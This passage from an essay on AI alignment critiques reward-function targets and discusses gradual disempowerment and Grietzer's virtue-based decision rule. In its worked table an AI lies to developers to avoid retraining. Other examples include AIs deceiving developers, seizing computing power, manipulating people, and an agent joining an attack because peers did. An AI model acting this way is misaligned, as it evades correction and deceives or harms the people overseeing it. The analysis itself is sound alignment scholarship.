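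Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Russell points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. A machine could try to learn people's mistakes along with their preferences, but it would need some prior assumptions about how people go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that even a machine that favours simple explanations can't rule out, from behaviour alone, that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

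Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward functions work well enough for jobs like buying groceries, where people happily trade quality against cost. They propose that a general assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant would help the would-be nurse think through the choice without pretending to know the answer. They also argue that much current training already works this way, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it satisfies their own desires.

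*The self-unalignment problem* makes a related point about conflict within one person. It models a human as a set of parts that want different things, plus a process that turns those wants into action. An AI could, in a sense, do what the user wants by serving either the result of that process, which is usually what the person asks for, or the parts. If asked to make someone more productive at work, an AI that serves the result might make them stop caring about their friends and about art. If asked to book a holiday for a couple, an AI that serves the parts might work out that the user would leave their partner after enough reflection, and choose a dreadful hotel to speed up the break-up.

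Russell recognizes this kind of difficulty. He asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and worries that it might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He lists these as open research problems for his approach, while the critics think they are reasons to doubt the target itself. The critics have the stronger argument when an AI would manage large parts of someone's life, but a fixed hidden goal is a good model when an AI is helping someone build a house in Minecraft.

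### Context independence

The last assumption is that researchers can solve the problem separately from the markets, states and institutions that build and use AI. Grietzer considers this the central fault of the Berkeley Model. Following Eckersley's worry about profit-maximising AI, the essay argues that commercial pressure, bureaucracy and political conflict will influence how people design advanced AI and how companies and governments use it.

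*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could go badly without any AI staging a takeover. One author is at the AI Objectives Institute, so the paper isn't entirely independent support. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work instead, that link weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and those that keep humans in charge lose out to competitors that don't.

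People might stay comfortable for a long time while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans are still rich but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment.

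A believer in the Berkeley Model could reasonably reply that designers' intentions aren't the same as a human utility function. An AI that had humanity's values would see where things were heading and try to prevent it. So the paper's conclusion counts against a world of many AIs that each obey a company or a government, and much less against a single dominant AI that serves everyone. But companies are building AIs that obey, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. To build one that serves everyone, somebody would have to decide whose values go in and make everyone else accept the decision. That is a political task, so it would need the institutions that the model left out.

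*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Nothing has interrupted it so far, but a society visibly losing control of its economy might well try to interrupt it.

Grietzer admits that the institutional view also assumes AI is "at least minimally controllable", since an AI that nobody can direct won't serve a corporation's profit motive any more than it will serve the public. The essay therefore calls for work on both technical safety and institutional reform, and warns that too much attention to present harms can hide technical dangers. For example, research that helps AI understand social situations may also make it better at manipulating people.

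The admission weakens the essay's criticism of the Berkeley Model, because the problem of takeover has to be at least partly solved before it can matter for long whom AI serves. But institutions matter even before then, because they help decide whether a company releases a system it isn't sure it can control.

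## Alternatives to giving AI a goal: human capabilities and practices

In the 2024 post, Grietzer rejects repairing the Berkeley Model by adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, so that companies and governments have to be aligned as well as machines. Grietzer's objection is that this implies good institutions get people to carry out "some preconceived utility function" together. That would be an odd description of a parliament or a trade union, which people use partly to work out what they want.

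The post presents the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as a better alternative, but leaves the explanation to the next post. A search in December 2026 did not find that post, though it may exist on the institute's own site.

### Judging AI by what people can do

A capability in this sense is a person's real opportunity to do or be something they have reason to value, such as being well fed or taking part in local politics. The term doesn't refer to an AI's abilities. In Sen's example, a person who is starving and a person who is fasting both go hungry, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Money and possessions matter for what people can do with them, so a bicycle does little for someone who can't ride. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to how well off people are, since those who have had few choices for a long time often learn to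 want little.

Suppose two AI tutors raise marks by the same amount and pupils like them equally. One explains things until the pupils can write an essay on their own, and the other writes most of the essay for them. The capabilities approach distinguishes the two tutors even though the marks and ratings don't. It also explains what is wrong with TJ's "aligned paternalism", in which humans are happy but decide nothing.

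The approach can turn back into a utility function, though. A primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the capability approach*, recommends maximising capabilities, so somebody has to decide how much mobility is worth how much education. Those weights produce a single number to maximise. Nussbaum avoids a single total by listing central capabilities and asking for a minimum level of each for everyone. Sen would let communities set their own priorities among capabilities, without producing a global ranking.

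The You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Capability-Sensitive Framework for AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Saptasomabuddha and colleagues. Its "capability floor" forbids any AI system from pushing anyone below a threshold for essential freedoms. An automated benefits office would break this rule if a few disabled claimants could no longer appeal, even if everyone else got their money faster.

All this is useful to a regulator, but much less useful for working out how an AI agent should decide what to do, which is the subject of Grietzer's next essay.

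### Doing mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality*, published in the online magazine The Gradient on 18 February 2026, Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The 2024 post made no claim this strong. Someone could accept its objection to a preconceived utility function and still want AIs to have goals.

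Grietzer thinks people act within practices, a term inspired by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which actions that meet the standards well tend to bring about more such actions. Friendship, sport and art are practices, but the essay's main example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it.

Tao says good mathematics can mean many things, such as an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear exposition. He says the best work is also part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to further ones. He adds that work that is good in one sense tends to produce work that is good in the others, and guesses that a universal notion of mathematical quality may underlie them all.

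Grietzer argues that the larger story matters for more than the proofs and theorems it yields. If the larger kind of excellence keeps producing the smaller kinds and also renews itself, that is evidence that it is real and worth caring about. Someone who sorts values into ends and means might instead conclude from the same facts that we really want the proofs and theorems, and that the larger story is only a means to them. Health is similar to the larger kind of excellence. A tiger that is healthy now will probably be healthy in five minutes, partly because it is healthy now, and this is part of what we mean by health.

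A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a friend deepens a friendship by being a good friend. Grietzer sums this up as "promote x x-ingly" and calls this way of deliberating eudaimonic rationality, after the Greek word for active flourishing.

It works only if doing x well leads to more x. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. In mathematics, it requires that the most excellent mathematical actions also be roughly the best ones for producing future excellence. The match is only rough because of odd cases. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to research mathematics on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie do some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics more than a new theorem would.

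The condition compares mathematical actions only with each other, so it could hold even if stealing a data centre would help mathematics more than proving any theorem.

### Why maximising goes wrong

Grietzer's "type mismatch" is between this way of deliberating and that of an agent that values outcomes separately from the means. For example, scientists who want to spread the truth could publish research, but they could also use fraud, threats and propaganda. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* to argue that a community of scientists who simply maximised truth would predictably resort to those other methods. Science works better when researchers mostly try to influence it through research, because others can then reject a bad idea even if its author is certain of it. An AI that bypassed this check would replace a whole field's judgement with its own.

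Quantities of excellence also stop making sense outside the practice. If an AI's goal is to maximise philosophical excellence, and Aristotle's work ranks near the top, should it fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece? If not, is that because repeated work counts for less, or because longer traditions count for more? Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher choosing what to write next never has to ask them. On this view, human values look hopelessly fragile only because someone has tried to turn them into a formula for ranking universes.

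This argument is less persuasive about budgets than about universes. A government that must choose between funding a philosophy department and funding a hospital has to compare the two practices, and it can't do that by being good at philosophy.

Practices also need outside help: mathematicians need offices, and couples sometimes need a therapist. Grietzer calls providing this help a support practice, and thinks a theory of AI alignment should basically be a theory of how to do it well. A good therapist, for instance, helps a relationship without taking it over. But Grietzer admits that being a good therapist to one couple doesn't protect anyone else. For example, a marriage-therapist AI on Mars might treat its clients impeccably and still harvest the Earth for computing power to treat them better.

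Grietzer's answer is to treat virtues such as kindness and honesty as practices that govern how an agent does everything else, including mathematics and marriage therapy. A kind agent wants more kindness in future but will promote it only by kind means. Grietzer thinks this meets the material efficacy condition because there is usually a way to encourage kindness that is both kind and effective.

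The same reasoning applies to safety properties such as transparency. An AI with the goal of maximising its transparency over its lifetime might deceive its developers to stop them from making it less transparent. *Aligning to Virtues*, a separate forum post in favour of virtue-based AI, points out a different weakness in a flat rule against lying. Someone can follow the rule and still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that others have understood correctly.

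### The decision rule

Grietzer offers a first attempt at a rule for such an agent. Each action is rated by how x it is, where x could be "honest" or "kind". For each action, the agent adds a bounded score based on this rating to a more tightly bounded score based on the total x-ness it expects of its future actions. It picks the action with the highest sum.

Suppose an AI has made a mistake in a company's accounts and its developer asks what happened. The present score is capped at 10 and the future score at 3. All the numbers are invented.

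| Action | Honesty now | Expected future honesty, before the cap | Future score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 9 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Explain slightly less, and set up a log that will expose later mistakes | 8.5 | 400 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Lie, to avoid retraining that would make it less honest | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 4 |

The future score is 3*F*/(*F* + 200), where *F* is the expected future honesty before the cap. This score approaches 3 but never exceeds it. The rule picks the slightly less candid answer with the log. An agent that added up all the honesty would lie, because a million outweighs everything else.

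With these caps, no amount of future honesty can make up for losing more than three points of honesty now. But a designer has to choose the caps, and that choice can change the result. If the future cap were 30, the lie would score higher, 31 to 28.5.

As Grietzer states it, the rule also has a small problem, because the bound applies to the *expected* total. A 1% chance of a million counts as 10,000, which scores about 2.9. An answer that scored only 7.2 for honesty now but came with that chance would narrowly beat the full explanation. Capping each possible outcome before averaging would fix this, because the chance would then add at most 1% of 3, or 0.03.

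The simple rule counts only the agent's own future actions, although the essay also discusses promoting kindness in others. In a note, Grietzer suggests adding another score for what other agents do.

### Is this still a goal?

An agent that adds up scores and picks the highest is maximising something. Grietzer grants this in the notes, writing that eudaimonic deliberation can still be described as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. The same point came up in a LessWrong discussion, *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, where one participant wrote that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function and another answered that this is true only "in a boring sense".

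The reply seems right, but it means Grietzer's main claim is narrower than it sounds. The agents that Grietzer calls consequentialist hardly care whether they perform a given action themselves, as long as the rest of history goes the same way. The agent in the illustration does care, because it loses eight points if it lies, however well things turn out. So the two kinds of agent would behave differently. It would be more accurate to say that rational AIs shouldn't have goals that they value apart from the means.

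Someone also has to decide what counts as honest. Grietzer proposes starting with a judge, probably a language model, that rates actions for a quality such as honesty. Developers would train an AI on those ratings and then use that AI to build a better judge, while human experts check the improvement. The standard can develop over time, but people still choose the initial standard and the experts.

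*Aligning to Virtues* argues that choosing virtues for an AI is easier than choosing outcomes, because people agree more about virtues than about most other values. Commenters doubted that this agreement goes very deep. One asked what an AI would have a duty to, and whether "honor" might mean the kind that leads to killings. Another warned that virtues turn into vices under too much pressure, as when courage becomes recklessness, and that an AI could always call an attack justice on the grounds that the other side broke its word first.

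That commenter also argued that anyone who could reliably give an AI these virtues could probably get it to value humanity directly, which would make the virtues unnecessary. Someone replied that we more or less know how to raise virtuous people, and even dogs can learn something like virtue, but it isn't clear what raising a good consequentialist would mean. That is a fair reason to start with virtues, but it doesn't show that a virtue would survive in a system much more capable than its teachers, which was the commenter's worry.

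Another objection from the LessWrong discussion is that a virtue is only the behaviour that some motive produces, not a motive itself. Maximising is a general method for turning intelligence into action, in which the agent predicts the results of each option and picks the best. According to the objector, nobody has a comparable method for loyalty, so a programmer would have to write down what a loyal friend does in one situation after another. Someone correctly replied that Aristotle's virtues include practical wisdom, which covers predicting consequences, but practical wisdom isn't a method of this kind.

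Grietzer's rule is one alternative to giving AI a goal. It uses a maximiser's method, and the hard part is rating how honest each answer is. This is less of a problem than it was when programmers wrote every rule by hand, because language models can judge the honesty of answers that nobody listed in advance.

### Would the agent stay within the practice?

Grietzer worries that even an AI devoted to mathematics might seize the world's computers. A mathematician working on a proof with pen and paper is doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether she still is when she takes the bus to the office or buys amphetamines. The same question would arise if an AI opened a programming console, searched for papers or harvested the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries that could exclude the last of these, and calls the prospects "good, but not simple".

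Grietzer's training method depends on there being enough good ways to achieve a goal without gaining general power, so that the AI doesn't lose much by avoiding it. The essay's appendix illustrates this with two routes to great acting. Someone could first become President of the United States, since famous directors would then be keen to help, or they could start in a regional theatre, act well and get invited to work with better directors. The theatre route builds skills and a reputation that are useful mainly for acting, while the presidency brings power that is useful for anything. It is plausible that acting has enough good routes like the theatre one, but nobody has shown this for work that takes huge amounts of computing power.

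Virtues that apply everywhere are supposed to cover what the boundaries miss. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that an AI devoted to equality might gain a lot of power and enforce equality on everyone. Grietzer's rule would block this if seizing power rated low enough as an act of equality. But the AI could still seize power through many small steps that each lost only half a point.

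One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* raised the problem of competition, arguing that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to one that did whatever it took. Grietzer's own example partly supports this. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can keep improving without becoming less nice. That room for improvement is enough for a training method, but not for a company that can hire the ruthless manager. Kulveit and colleagues describe competitive pressure on firms that keep humans in charge, and firms with scrupulous AIs would face it too.

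### Would machines learn it?

Grietzer also needs practices to be "natural" for machines, meaning mostly that they are easy to learn and stable under further training. Grietzer argues that training reinforces whatever succeeds. If honest actions help later honest actions succeed, each success strengthens the habit of honesty, including in any smaller processes the agent uses to do its work. Grietzer compares this with a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and pays it more whenever it reports finding an enemy. The police may grow until they distort the government that created them.

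A reader of The Gradient liked the formula but didn't see why it should apply to machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have some other excellence of their own, Grietzer needs to say what it is and why it would match human virtues. The machine's nature is a bit beside the point, since Grietzer is asking what machines can learn, but the reader's doubt also applies to whether they can learn human virtues. Another commenter, on *Aligning to Virtues*, expects reinforcement learning to erode virtues, because it punishes a model for resisting temptation whenever giving in would have earned more reward.

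Grietzer has funding for some experiments that could test this. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Grietzer proposed to spend three to four months turning the theory into testable guidelines for training language models. Grietzer's profile there shows two donations of $10,000. One funder, Gavin Leech, wrote that the usual funders had turned the project down and that it was an open question whether current models could hold a stable loop of this kind. Leech praised Grietzer's experimental skill and disclosed that Grietzer had worked on several projects at Leech's company. The project's volunteer advisers include Tan Zhi-Xuan, lead author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

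The work has taken much longer than planned. According to the latest updates, experiments with Joel Lehman are in progress, but a search found no published results. So the main claim about machines remains untested, at least in public.

### Flourishing and appropriateness

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar place and discusses AI for human flourishing. Its authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Oxford's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing. But someone could treat flourishing as one more outcome to maximise, so an interest in it doesn't settle the dispute about goals.

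Seb Krier, one of these authors, also worked on the "theory of appropriateness", a series of papers led by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) began the series by observing that what is appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant isn't appropriate for a customer-service representative. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as something like language models that complete patterns learned from their culture. A person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The theory doesn't need a utility function, and preferences form in the process.

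Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but think their theory explains this more simply than theories in which people maximise utility. Their theory isn't obviously simpler, because it replaces each person's list of preferences with a whole language model.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare the usual AI alignment researcher to an astronomer looking for the true structure of human values. They would prefer a tailor, who stitches together communities that continue to disagree. Their view is close to Grietzer's complaint about preconceived utility functions, and a reader commenting on *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers* asked whether the two were related.

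Leibo and colleagues differ from Grietzer over where standards come from. For Leibo and colleagues, norms are largely arbitrary and last because people reward and punish each other. For Grietzer, a practice has standards of its own, and meeting them tends to produce more good work. The agent that carried on with the Hugging Face attack because its peers were doing it fits the first account fairly well, since it did what similar agents did in the same situation. An agent that was honest in Grietzer's sense would at least have had a reason to stop.
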